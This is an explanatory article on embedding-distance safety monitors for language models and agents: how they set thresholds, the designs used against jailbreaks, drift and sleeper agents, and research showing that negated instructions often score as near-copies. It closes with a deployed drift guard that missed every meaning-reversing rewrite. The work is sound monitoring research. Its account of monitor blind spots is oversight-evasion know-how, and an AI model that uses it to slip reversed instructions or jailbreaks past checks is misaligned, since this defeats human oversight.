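# What embedding-distance safety monitors fail to see

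## What is an embedding-distance monitor, and what is it asked to notice?

An embedding-distance monitor is an automatic safety check that converts a text into a list of numbers and raises an alarm when that list is too far from the list for an approved text, or too close to the list for a forbidden one. Developers use these monitors with language models, the systems behind chatbots, and with agents, which are language models that act by calling software tools. The monitor may check a user's request, a model's answer, an instruction that a program has reworded, or the reasoning an agent writes down before it acts.

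The list of numbers is the text's *embedding*, and the model that produces it is a *sentence encoder*. Most encoders come from search, where they are used to find passages relevant to a query, and safety monitors generally use them unchanged. The encoder's training therefore determines what kind of closeness a monitor measures.

### From a text to a vector

An encoder cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A neural network then computes one vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token. Each vector also depends on the surrounding tokens, so "delete" can get a different vector in "Do not delete the backups" than in "Delete the backups".

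The last step, *pooling*, reduces the token vectors to a single one. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings*, survey the usual choices: keep only the first token's vector, keep only the last one's, or take the mean of them all. For token vectors h₁ to hₙ, mean pooling gives

e = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n.

An encoder that uses mean pooling produces a vector of the same size whether the text is a four-word command or a page of instructions. *Giga-Embeddings* (Kolodin, Krasnoperov and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent family of encoders that use mean pooling and produce vectors of between 1,024 and 2,048 numbers, depending on the model.

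Pooling alone does not make a good encoder. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, averaged the token vectors of BERT, a standard language model of the time, and compared the resulting similarities with human ratings. The average correlation was 0.55, lower than the 0.61 for GloVe, an older method with one fixed vector per word. Encoders are therefore trained further, today mostly with *contrastive* training.

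In contrastive training the encoder gets an anchor text x, a related text y⁺ and several unrelated texts y⁻. The usual loss, InfoNCE, is

loss = −log [ exp(s(x, y⁺)/τ) / ( exp(s(x, y⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(s(x, y⁻)/τ) ) ],

where s is the similarity of two embeddings and τ, the temperature, sets how sharply the loss punishes a wrong ranking. Training lowers the loss by pulling the related text toward the anchor and pushing the others away. Kolodin and colleagues fine-tune with seven unrelated texts per anchor and a temperature of 0.02. At that temperature a lead of 0.1 in similarity multiplies a candidate's weight by e⁵, about 148. Note also what the formula leaves open: adding the same amount to every similarity does not change the loss at all. The training settles which text is nearer, and says little about how near "near" should be.

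The choice of pairs matters at least as much as the formula. Zhang and colleagues describe large training sets that pair web pages' titles with their bodies, questions with their answers, papers' titles with their abstracts, and social media posts with their comments. The paired texts are related but need not agree. A comment that calls a post nonsense counts as a positive match for it, just as a comment that praises it does. Some training does mark disagreement. Reimers and Gurevych, for example, used about a million sentence pairs labeled entailment, contradiction or neutral. Encoders therefore differ in how much their training pushed a statement and its denial apart, and they should not be treated as interchangeable.

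### From a vector to an alarm

The standard measure of closeness is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the sum is 24 and each length is 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Many monitors instead use the distance 1 − cos, which is 0.04 here.

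A monitor flags a text when the measured distance exceeds a set *threshold*. Suppose it measures how far seven rewritten instructions are from their originals. Four of the rewrites are acceptable, with distances of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.35, and three are bad, with distances of 0.15, 0.30 and 0.40. With a threshold of 0.25, the monitor catches two of the three bad rewrites and flags one of the four acceptable ones, a *false positive rate* of 25 percent. With a threshold of 0.12, it catches all three bad rewrites but also flags half of the acceptable ones.

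*AUROC*, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. The seven rewrites make twelve bad-good pairs, and in nine of them the bad rewrite has the larger distance, so the AUROC is 9/12 = 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that bad cases tend to look safer than good ones.

A threshold set for one encoder does not carry over to another. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Safe-Embed*, measured the cosine similarity between random pairs from a mix of safe and unsafe prompts for eleven encoders. The mean was 0.09 for one Sentence-BERT model and 0.72 for the smallest Sentence-T5 model. A monitor using that Sentence-T5 model with a cutoff of 0.6 would treat almost any two prompts as close.

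### Four designs

The most direct design compares a text with its approved original. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited thresholds in shipped software, including a guard that compares a rewritten instruction with the approved wording and fires when their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. The same comparison can track *drift*, a system's gradual departure from its starting behavior.

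Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, apply an embedding-distance monitor to a model that critiques and revises its own work over up to 20 cycles. At each cycle they embed the current answer and the initial model's answer, and compute (1 − cos)/2, which runs from 0 for the same direction to 1 for opposite directions. Comparing with the initial model rather than the previous cycle keeps many small changes from adding up unnoticed. This semantic distance has a weight of 0.38 in a Goal Drift Index, which also covers changes in the statistical distribution of answers (0.29), formatting (0.21) and vocabulary (0.12). The process stops when the index exceeds 0.44.

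Even an answer whose embedding pointed in exactly the opposite direction would add only 0.38 to the index, so the semantic term can never trigger the alarm alone. The index also measures change rather than fault. On the 63 tasks that tested truthfulness, it averaged 0.354, below the threshold, while separate rule checks logged 170 violations, 91 of them fabrications. Sahoo and colleagues also acknowledge that if the starting model is already misaligned, measuring distance from it may not reveal the problem.

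Often a monitor has a collection of acceptable texts to compare with instead of a single approved one. It can then average their embeddings into a *centroid* and measure the distance from that. A proposed detector for sleeper agents, models that behave well until some trigger appears, uses this design. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes the same design for monitoring the reasoning of agents in banks. It is meant to catch an agent that keeps approving the same share of loans but for different reasons, which a check on outputs alone would miss.

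The monitor embeds the written reasoning from certified runs, at least 500 of them for the riskiest agents, and averages the embeddings into a centroid called the "Golden Path". In operation, it averages the agent's 100 most recent embeddings and measures the cosine distance (1 − cos) between that average and the Golden Path. To set the alarm threshold, it repeatedly draws two random samples from the certified runs, of the same sizes as in operation, and measures the distance between their averages. It then picks a threshold that these distances exceed only as often as the false-alarm budget allows, say 5 percent of the time. If an agent's distance exceeds the threshold, a human reviews the agent, and if it exceeds one and a half times the threshold, the monitor takes the agent offline.

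In Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulation, this procedure separated ten unchanged agents from seven altered ones without error. They used artificial vectors instead of text and shifted the altered agents' vectors by a large amount. This is decent evidence for the calibration, but no evidence that a real encoder's vectors would move when an agent's reasons change.

To detect harmful prompts, a monitor usually does the opposite and compares each prompt with known bad examples. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes collecting known attacks, embedding them with one encoder, and storing the vectors in a database. The monitor then embeds each incoming prompt and flags it if its similarity to a stored entry passes a threshold. The operator tunes that threshold to the false positive rate the application can tolerate.

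*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) scores each prompt by its three most similar entries in a store of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. A second tool compares the prompts that pass with summaries of attack strategies, and another agent inspects the model's answer. The complete system flagged every prompt built on two fixed templates, but 70 to 77 percent of those from PAIR, an automated method that keeps revising its prompts. A similarity search could be expected to produce roughly this gap, though the figures do not separate its effect from that of the other parts.

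The remaining design drops the fixed reference text and trains a classifier on *frozen* embeddings, meaning that the encoder itself stays unchanged. Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex-Guard*, embed prompts as 384 numbers and try seven kinds of classifier on them. The simplest, logistic regression, multiplies each number in the embedding x by a learned weight, adds a constant b, and converts the sum into a probability of harm:

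p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b))).

A classifier that takes a weighted sum of an embedding's entries is closely related to the centroid design. When embeddings have length 1, the cosine with a centroid is also a weighted sum of the entries, but its weights come from averaging examples of one kind rather than from learning what separates two kinds. The classifier is not strictly a distance monitor, but it uses the same embedding and also needs a threshold. Ahmed and colleagues block at a probability of 0.25 by default, and had to lower the threshold to 0.03 to detect one family of structured jailbreaks well. They note that the lower threshold may also block more harmless prompts.

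### Why developers choose them

The main appeal of embedding distance is speed. A *cross-encoder*, which reads two texts together and outputs one score, has to run again for every pair. Reimers and Gurevych calculated that finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences this way takes nearly 50 million runs, or about 65 hours on 2019 hardware. Embedding all 10,000 sentences took about 5 seconds, and comparing the vectors took about 0.01 seconds. A monitor can likewise embed its reference texts in advance, so it only has to process the new text.

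Ahmed and colleagues report that a complete check on a prompt takes their monitor 37.6 milliseconds, compared with 255 for Llama Guard 2, a language model that Meta trained to classify unsafe content. Their encoder has 33 million parameters, while language models commonly have billions. It can run on the operator's own machines, so a hospital or bank doesn't need to send its users' prompts to an outside moderation service.

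These monitors also need only *black-box access*, meaning they use the monitored model's input and output text but not its weights or internal activations, so they can be used with commercial models whose makers disclose neither. A database of known attacks is also easy to extend. Chang and colleagues started their system without its usual initial knowledge and let it store the attacks that it had missed on input but caught on output. Its detection rate rose from 3 to 80 percent after an average of 90 attack prompts, with no retraining.

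### Two ways to be wrong

Suppose the approved instruction is "Do not delete the backups" and a program rewrites it as "Delete the backups". The two sentences contain five distinct words and share three, so their *lexical overlap*, measured by the Jaccard index (shared words divided by all distinct words), is 3/5 = 0.6. If the program instead writes "Keep every saved copy", the rewrite agrees with the original but shares no words with it, so the overlap is 0. Judged by lexical overlap, the rewrite that reverses the instruction appears more faithful than the one that agrees with it.

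An embedding captures more than word counts, so a good encoder may well place "Keep every saved copy" near the original. But the example shows two separate errors a monitor can make. It can miss an important change, such as the loss of "do not", or react to an unimportant one, such as the new vocabulary.

The effect of each error depends on the monitor's design. When the monitor compares a text with an approved reference, ignoring a change that matters lets a bad rewrite through, and reacting to a harmless change causes a false alarm. With a store of forbidden prompts, the effects are reversed. Kim and colleagues give the example of "What's the best way to gut a human?" and the same question about a fish, which share seven of nine distinct words. If the question about the human is in the store and changing the last word barely changes the embedding, the monitor blocks the question about the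 fish. An unsafe request in entirely different words may be far from every stored entry and pass.

Their measurements suggest that encoders don't make either error uniformly. Across 250 pairs, each made up of a safe prompt and a similar unsafe one, similarity was comparatively low where the prompts used one word in two senses or used a figure of speech, so the encoders did pick up a difference in meaning despite the shared wording. Similarity was high where safety depended on context. For example, most encoders put a question about stealing a car in the video game GTA 4 close to the same question with no mention of the game.

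Moving the threshold helps only if the score already ranks the cases correctly. If an encoder places "Delete the backups" closer to the approved instruction than the faithful rewording "Keep every saved copy", any threshold that flags the deletion will also flag the rewording. The AUROC for those two rewrites is then 0.

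## Why can a distance miss something the embedding contains?

When an encoder places a reversed instruction closer to the original than a faithful rewording, the embedding may not record the reversal, or it may record it clearly in only a small part of the vector. In the second case, the cosine similarity barely changes because it sums over all the entries, but another way of reading the same vector could catch the reversal. If the vector doesn't record the reversal at all, no threshold or classifier applied to that vector will help.

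Researchers usually test whether an embedding records a property by training a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that predicts the property from a weighted sum of the vector's components. To test whether the property affects the distance, they have to measure separately whether texts that share the property have noticeably higher cosine similarities than texts that don't.

### Sentiment in eleven encoders

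Moghadasi (2026), in *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind*, made both measurements for sentiment, meaning whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. The paper tested eleven encoders dating from 2021 to 2026, with about 22 million to 4 billion parameters. For each encoder, Moghadasi trained a probe on 4,000 labeled sentences from SST-2, a standard dataset, tested it on 872 others, and repeated this on a second collection of reviews.

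The probes detected sentiment well. On SST-2, their accuracy ranged from 77.4 percent for MiniLM, a small encoder from 2021, to 91.3 percent for Qwen3-Embedding-4B, the largest in the group.

For the distance, Moghadasi defines the *Attribute Alignment Gap* (AAG), the average cosine similarity of pairs with the same label minus the average for pairs with different labels:

AAG = mean of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) where yᵢ = yⱼ − mean of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) where yᵢ ≠ yⱼ.

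Here eᵢ is the embedding of text i and yᵢ is its label. Across all eleven encoders and both collections, the gap ranged from 0.003 to 0.064, and newer or larger encoders did not have consistently larger gaps.

It may seem odd that a probe can do so well with so little separation. When the two labels are equally common and the embeddings have length 1, the AAG works out as half the squared distance between the two centroids:

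AAG = ½ ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖².

Qwen3-Embedding-4B had a gap of 0.029 on SST-2, which puts the average embeddings of positive and negative sentences about 0.24 apart. That is small compared with the 1.41 between two vectors at right angles, but a probe's accuracy depends on how 0.24 compares with the scatter along the line joining the two averages. A typical entry in a unit vector of 2,560 entries is about 0.02 in size, so the scatter in any single direction can be small too.

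For each test sentence, Moghadasi also ranked the other test sentences by similarity and scored how high those with the same sentiment came. The score, mean average precision, is 100 for a perfect ranking and about 50 for chance. Qwen3-Embedding-4B, which had the best probe, reached only 64.3, and the best encoder on SST-2 reached 73.6.

These ranking scores are better evidence than the AAG. As Moghadasi acknowledges, the AAG is an absolute margin, and its scale depends on how close together an encoder places all its texts. E5-large has a smaller AAG than Jina-v5-small (0.023 against 0.039) but ranks sentences by sentiment considerably better (72.2 against 63.2).

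The same caution applies to the other properties that Moghadasi measured. The table gives seven of the nine. "Lift" is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, in percentage points. The lift values are for the 2026 encoder Harrier-0.6B.

| Property | Lift | AAG, MiniLM | AAG, E5-large | AAG, Harrier-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | +62.9 | 0.080 | 0.020 | 0.043 |
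| Subjective or objective | +42.8 | 0.045 | 0.015 | 0.050 |
| Emotion (six kinds) | +35.6 | 0.017 | 0.009 | 0.015 |
| Stance on climate | +10.7 | 0.054 | 0.014 | 0.026 |
| Sentiment of tweets | +9.7 | 0.016 | 0.005 | 0.008 |
| Irony | +4.6 | 0.011 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Hate speech | −1.6 | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

A small AAG cannot by itself establish that a distance misses a property. In the top row, topic's gap is also under 0.1, even though topic is the property that contrastive training most directly encourages. This makes Moghadasi's conclusion, that the split between probe and distance is general, hard to accept as it stands.

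For hate speech, however, the probe did slightly worse than always guessing the most common label, and for offensiveness it did only 0.3 points better. Moghadasi rightly counts both as information missing from the embedding rather than information the distance ignores. Accuracy can hide a weak signal when one label dominates, and a more complex classifier might find something that a weighted sum can't. Still, these results give developers little reason to expect that they can detect hate speech by reweighting a general-purpose embedding.

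In *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, Nastase and Merlo (2025) used four language models of the BERT family to represent each sentence both by the mean of its token vectors and by the vector of a special first token. In ELECTRA and DeBERTa, these two representations were almost at right angles, yet classifiers performed about equally well with either one on most kinds of linguistic task. In RoBERTa, the two were close together, but classifiers performed very differently depending on which one they used. Cosine similarity was therefore a poor guide to what the vectors contained, although none of these models had the extra training that turns a language model into a sentence encoder.

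In *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined the internal vectors of three chat models while each played 30 different characters. Linear probes identified the character with an average AUROC of 0.73 to 0.97, depending on the model, while a vote among the ten nearest vectors by cosine scored 0.56 to 0.77. The vote improved by 0.10 to 0.14 when the researchers kept only ten directions, chosen using the probe's weights. Keeping the ten directions with the most variance instead made it slightly worse, so the improvement depended on which directions were kept and not just on using fewer.

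Sun and colleagues also report a contrary result for the sentiment of single sentences. The probe's lead over the cosine vote was only 0.03 to 0.09, and choosing directions helped one model slightly and hurt the other two. This seems to conflict with Moghadasi's findings, though the models and tests differ. One possible reason is that a vote depends only on which texts are nearest, and a weak but consistent effect on similarity can determine which those are. A monitor with a fixed threshold needs a large difference in similarity.

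### The arithmetic of a reversal

Moghadasi explains the split by the small share of the embeddings' variance that sentiment accounts for. This *variance share* is the variance along w, the unit vector pointing from one centroid to the other, divided by the total variance. On SST-2 it was 2.4 percent for MiniLM, 4.3 percent for Qwen3-Embedding-4B, 6.6 percent for Harrier-0.6B and 6.7 percent for E5-large.

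A simplified calculation shows what such a share does to a threshold. Take an embedding e of length 1, and split it into a part of size a along w and a remainder r at right angles to w:

e = a·w + r, where a² + ‖r‖² = 1.

Now reverse the property and change nothing else. The new embedding is e′ = −a·w + r, also of length 1, so

cos(e, e′) = ‖r‖² − a² = 1 − 2a².

If the property accounts for 4 percent of the squared length, then a² = 0.04 and the cosine between the two texts' embeddings is 0.92. A probe along w gives +0.2 for one text and −0.2 for the other, so it separates them.

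Suppose a faithful paraphrase of the same text scores 0.85 because its new wording shifts many other entries a little. Any threshold that catches the reversal, which scores 0.92, also flags the paraphrase. The reversal would score lower than the paraphrase only if the property made up more than 7.5 percent of the embedding's squared length.

This is an idealization. A real edit changes more than one coordinate, and the 0.85 is an assumed value. The variance share is also not quite the same as a², because variance measures spread around the average embedding, while a² is a share of the whole vector's squared length. If all of an encoder's embeddings share a large component, a property can account for 4 percent of the variance but much less than 4 percent of the squared length.

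The AAG gives a second estimate of the similarity between a sentence and its reversal. In the same simplified model, same-label pairs score on average 2a² higher than opposite-label pairs, so a reversal lowers the cosine by exactly the AAG. Moghadasi's range of 0.003 to 0.064 then corresponds to similarities of 0.997 down to 0.936. These are all above the earlier figure of 0.92, so reversals may be even harder for the monitor to detect than that figure suggested. The next section looks at measurements of whether real negations behave this way.

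### How training could produce the split

The matching pairs in contrastive training mostly share a topic and need not agree. Moghadasi points out that "this film is superb" and "this film is dreadful", which differ in a single word, are therefore close to an ideal matching pair.

We can calculate this pressure from the InfoNCE loss. Suppose again that sentiment takes up 4 percent of the squared length. A matching pair with opposite sentiments then loses 0.08 in similarity. At the temperature of 0.02 that Kolodin and colleagues used, this multiplies the pair's weight in the loss by e⁻⁴, or about 0.018. Training can recover the lost similarity by shrinking the sentiment component. If the training set instead listed the dreadful film as a non-match for the superb one, the same loss would push the component to grow.

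Broader work on contrastive learning supports this account. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) describes *feature suppression*, in which a model relies on some useful features and ignores others. The choice of matching and non-matching pairs strongly affects which features the model uses, and minimizing the InfoNCE loss does not in general prevent suppression. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) adds that suppression gets worse when irrelevant features make the examples easy to tell apart. Larger embeddings reduced suppression in an experiment with altered images of handwritten digits.

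The direct test would be to train two encoders that differ only in their training pairs. Moghadasi uses a weaker control with Jina-v5-small, which has separate modes for separate tasks. Switching it from retrieval to classification raised its sentiment ranking on SST-2 from 63.2 to 73.8, while the AAG hardly moved, from 0.039 to 0.043. A small network trained on sentiment labels, on top of the retrieval mode, reached 85.1. Because the switch recovers only about half of the possible gain "on the same weights", Moghadasi infers that the cause is the training objective and not how the user addresses the encoder.

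Switching modes replaces some of the model's weights with ones trained for a different objective. In the technical report *jina-embeddings-v5-text* (2026), Akram, Sturua and colleagues explain that each task has its own adapter, a set of about 20 million weights added to a frozen base model. They trained the classification adapter on pairs of texts with the same label, using seven differently labeled texts as non-matches.

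The control therefore shows that training on labels instead of topical relatedness improves the ranking by sentiment, but it does not isolate the effect of a prompt. The result fits Moghadasi's explanation rather well. The improvement may have been partial because the classification data covered many kinds of label, and because Akram and colleagues added a loss term that keeps the distances between texts similar to those in the base model.

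### What a repair costs

Moghadasi proposes the small network in that comparison as a fix. It takes the frozen embedding, passes it through a layer of 256 units and outputs a new vector of 128 numbers. Training uses a contrastive loss that treats any two sentences with the same sentiment as a match. Training on 4,000 labeled sentences takes seconds on an ordinary processor.

The repair raised sentiment's share of the variance to between 85.5 and 96.7 percent, increased the AAG by a factor of 7 to 61, and improved ranking scores by 9.8 to 26 points. For Qwen3-Embedding-4B, the ranking score on SST-2 rose from 64.3 to 90.3, while the probe's accuracy rose only from 91.3 to 92.9 percent. We would expect this if the embedding already contained the information and the repair mostly changed its weight.

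The drawback is worse performance on STS-B, a benchmark that compares similarity scores with human ratings of how close two sentences are in meaning. The rank correlation, multiplied by 100, fell by 38 to 41 points, from 82.0 to 44.4 for MiniLM, from 87.7 to 47.0 for E5-large and from 82.5 to 42.4 for Harrier-0.6B.

In the simplified model, some loss is unavoidable because giving one property more influence over the distance leaves less for the others. Lowering the cosine of a reversal from 0.92 to 0 requires stretching the property's coordinate about fivefold, so that it accounts for half of the squared length. Two sentences that share only their sentiment then have a similarity of 0.5, up from 0.04.

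Joining the new vector to the original one reduces the trade-off, but STS-B scores still fall by 2.4 to 12 points. Moghadasi trained the network only for sentiment and did not compare it with simpler methods, such as stretching the embedding along the probe's direction. A safety monitor would need to detect negations, swapped roles, changed doses and more. Each would require its own labeled examples, and nobody has yet shown that many such repairs can share one vector.

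This repair may not recover information about how two texts relate. Sentiment is a property of each text separately, but a monitor that checks a rewrite needs to know whether one text preserves what the other says. In *Verifiable but Not Predictable*, Li, Wu and Cui (2026) studied one such relation, whether a short proposition is part of what a longer sentence states. Cosine similarity could not verify it, and a sentence's embedding was not a weighted sum of its propositions' embeddings. An NLI model, which reads both texts and classifies whether one entails the other, was right 92.8 percent of the time.

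A linear probe could, however, partly recover *how many* propositions a sentence contains. That count correlates at 0.75 with the sentence's length, so a probe can appear successful by detecting length alone. Once Li and colleagues controlled for length, the probe's correlation with human counts was 0.40 to 0.49. Claims that an embedding "contains" a safety-relevant property need the same kind of check.

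### Is the vector too short?

A thousand or so numbers may also be too few to represent everything that matters, however well an encoder uses them. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a limit of this kind for search.

Consider n documents, and require that for every possible set of k of them there is some query that retrieves exactly that set. More precisely, each document in the set must score at least 2γ higher than every document outside it, where γ is the margin. With embeddings of length 1, the number of dimensions d then has to satisfy

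d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n. The proof is a packing argument. Queries that retrieve different sets must lie at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around them do not overlap. All these balls fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ, which has (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ times the volume of a small one. There cannot be more queries than that, and each set needs its own.

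For a million documents and a margin of 0.1, the bound is 12 dimensions for sets of two, 52 for sets of ten and 425 for sets of a hundred. Weller and colleagues built a test called LIMIT from 50,000 short profiles of the form "Jon likes apples". For each query, such as "Who likes apples?", two profiles are correct. Leading encoders struggled to get even 20 percent of the correct profiles into their top 100 results.

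The theorem doesn't seem to explain this failure. Weller and colleagues found that freely adjusted vectors could solve a smaller version of the task, with only 46 profiles, in 12 dimensions. Real encoders with hundreds or thousands of dimensions still failed, which they take as a sign of other weaknesses.

Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) replied with a positive result in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* If each query has k relevant documents in a collection of n, a number of dimensions proportional to k log n is enough to get almost the largest margin possible in any number of dimensions. Squaring the size of the collection only doubles that number. They also found that when every set of k documents must be retrievable, the largest possible margin is about 1/(2√k). For sets of 100 documents, this is about 0.05, so no number of dimensions can achieve the margin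 of 0.1 behind the figure of 425.

Their experiments suggest that the choice of loss matters too. With InfoNCE, the number of dimensions needed for sets of two grew with the number of documents, as Weller and colleagues had found. With the sigmoid loss, which is also contrastive, it stayed close to the theoretical minimum of five. These experiments adjusted the vectors directly, so they show which arrangements are possible but not whether an encoder would learn them from text.

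Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, addressed that gap with real document embeddings. For each query in 20 search datasets, they used the right answers to compute the best query vector they could. On nearly all the datasets, these vectors retrieved at least 95 percent of the relevant documents. Trained encoders, which have to produce the query vector from the query's text, rarely exceeded 50 percent. Fine-tuning mostly improved retrieval for the training queries. On BRIGHT, a set of search tasks that require reasoning, Qwen3-Embedding-4B retrieved 98 percent of the relevant documents for queries it had trained on and about 25 percent for new ones. Wikum and colleagues caution that part of the difference may come from their particular fine-tuning setup, but dimension clearly didn't limit these encoders.

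The theorem limits how many different combinations of documents a search system can return, so it does not explain blindness to negation. A monitor that compares an instruction with its rewrite has to make only one distinction, and a single dimension is enough for that, with +1 for the instruction and −1 for its denial. Longer vectors also did not reliably give sentiment more weight in Moghadasi's measurements. Sentiment's share of the variance was 4.3 percent in Qwen3-Embedding-4B, which has 2,560 dimensions, and 6.7 percent in E5-large, which has 1,024.

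## Can it see that an instruction has been negated?

Encoders could separate an instruction from its negation, but most published measurements suggest they barely do. But many of those measurements compare texts that differ in wording as well as meaning. When a reversal and a paraphrase are equally close to the original in wording, some encoders distinguish them fairly well.

### Negated sentences score as near-copies

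Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, took sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity on a scale from 0 to 1 and used a rule-based tool to negate the first sentence of each pair, turning "The horse is white" into "The horse is not white". Cao then checked whether eight general-purpose encoders placed the original sentence closer to its partner or to its negation.

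On average, the encoders placed a negated sentence about as close to the original as a loose paraphrase. The similarity between a sentence and its negation was always at least 0.6. When people had rated the paired sentence as unrelated to the original, the negation was closer in 99 percent of cases, which is reasonable because it is at least about the same subject. When the paired sentence was roughly equivalent (rated 0.6 to 0.8), the negation was still closer in 52 percent of cases. For the best paraphrases, rated above 0.8, the paraphrase was closer 77 percent of the time.

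One of Cao's examples pairs the headlines "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", whose similarity people rated 0.96. The encoder gte-base gave them a similarity of 0.82, lower than the 0.94 it gave the first headline and its negation. The two headlines share five of ten distinct words, while the first headline and its negation, formed by adding "not", share seven of eight.

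*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example for SONAR, a multilingual sentence encoder. The example is a 44-word sentence about funding that "may be available", taken from US federal regulations. Its similarity to a version with "may very well be available" was 0.96, and its similarity to a version with "may not be available" was 0.98. The negated version scored as closer to the original, but it also added only one word, while the other version added two.

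In *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026) kept the size of the edit constant by inserting one word at a random place in each sentence, either an article such as "the" or the word "not". They measured each edited sentence's similarity to the original and plotted the two sets of similarities as curves, which they call Concept Separation Curves. Overlap between the curves ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (identical), and the higher it is, the less the encoder distinguishes a negation from a stray article.

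On short Dutch descriptions of job skills, the overlap ranged by encoder from 0.02 for GroNLP, a Dutch model, to 0.98 for MPNet, with the multilingual LaBSE at 0.20. Longer sentences made the task harder. LaBSE's overlap on English web text was 0.36 for short sentences and 0.56 for sentences of all lengths.

Inserting words at random also produces many ungrammatical sentences. For MPNet, both kinds of insertion sometimes gave a cosine similarity near −1, which Keuren and colleagues attribute to the model's strong sensitivity to word position. These values are so unlike other measurements of MPNet that the experimental set-up may be at fault. The differences between the other models are more believable, and they make it risky to generalize about embeddings from one encoder.

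### The confounder

Frias argues that most tests of negation have a *confounder*, a second property that varies along with the one being tested. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, as in the backups example, but restate it by replacing most of the words. In Frias's corpus, natural reversals had a lexical overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and full restatements had about 0.06. If an encoder places the reversal closer to the original than the restatement, the shared wording may be the cause, so the result is weak evidence about whether the embedding registers the reversal.

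Writing the test sentences carefully does not solve this. Frias's first hand-written corpus failed the overlap check because two groups that should have matched averaged 0.72 and 0.52. For the final corpus, Frias generated the texts with a language model and matched their overlap for each original before running any encoder.

In the 2 × 2 design, each original comes with four new texts, which either keep or reverse its decision and share either many or few of its words. The table illustrates such a set for "Do not delete the backups", with the lexical overlap in parentheses. These sentences are not from Frias's corpus.

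| | Many shared words | Few shared words |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | Never delete the backups (0.50) | Keep every saved copy (0) |
| Opposite decision | Delete the backups (0.60) | Erase every saved copy (0) |

A naive test compares "Delete the backups" with "Keep every saved copy", which differ in both decision and wording. The balanced test compares only pairs in the same column, which have about the same word overlap. Frias built ten sets for each of two tasks: judging whether two hypotheses are the same, and judging whether a constraint survives a rewrite. That makes 80 pairs, ten per cell for each task. The test covered nine configurations of seven encoders.

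### Results with and without matched wording

On the naive comparison, every reversal scored closer to its original than every faithful restatement did in 13 of the 18 combinations of configuration and task, giving an AUROC of exactly 0.000. In the other five, the AUROC was at most 0.040. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because these results reach the smallest p-value that a paired test with ten originals can give, which is 2/2¹⁰, or about 0.002.

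With matched wording, the same configurations scored between 0.440 and 0.815, with medians of 0.74 for hypotheses and 0.73 for constraints. Frias also looked at the contrast that matters most for a monitor, between a complete reversal and a paraphrase that both have an overlap of about 0.72 with the original. The two best encoders were BGE, which scored 0.900 on hypotheses and 0.790 on constraints, and mxbai, which scored 0.895 and 0.820.

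Picking the best two of nine encoders after seeing the results slightly inflates their results. The samples are also small, and the confidence interval for the 0.900 result runs from 0.73 to 1.00. Still, the same two encoders did best on both tasks, and 8 of the 18 results for this contrast were clearly above chance. Together, these findings are decent evidence that some general-purpose encoders capture a reversal and that cosine similarity can reveal it.

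The confounder misled Frias too. In an early comparison, reversals moved the embedding less than restatements in all 180 cases, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3. Frias treated this as a main finding until language-model agents reviewed the work and found the difference in wording. With matched wording, reversals moved the embedding *more* than restatements in 29 of 36 comparisons. Frias suspects that naive tests of this kind are part of why people commonly believe embeddings can't represent negation.

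The naive comparison is more realistic for monitoring, though. Nobody matches the wording of real rewrites in advance, and a monitor has to pass a faithful restatement in new words while catching a reversal that changes one word. Even when the balanced test shows that an encoder can register negation, the naive test shows how easily differences in wording can obscure it.

Wording had by far the stronger influence in Frias's data. Every configuration scored at least 0.975 at telling high overlap from low. These scores are partly due to the large gap between the two levels, about 0.65 on the Jaccard index. With gaps of only 0.08 to 0.16, scores fell to between 0.62 and 0.93.

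### A deployed guard that caught nothing

Frias then tested the drift guard with the 0.60 threshold, which runs in a production system. It embeds instructions with nomic-embed-text-v1.5 and keeps 256 numbers of each embedding. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that break the meaning of an instruction. Twenty-six came from the project's own corpus, and the other 30 were written in a separate session with no access to that corpus or the code.

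The guard caught none of the 56. Their similarities ranged from 0.832 to 0.9997, so none came near the threshold. In one case, "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" became an instruction to administer the drug, with a similarity of 0.9608. In the simplified model of the previous section, the reversal would account for about 2 percent of the squared length.

The guard also flagged none of the 15 faithful rewrites, which scored between 0.869 and 0.993. It approved everything, so "0 of 56" alone does not show that it favored reversals. The immediate problem was a threshold far too low for this encoder.

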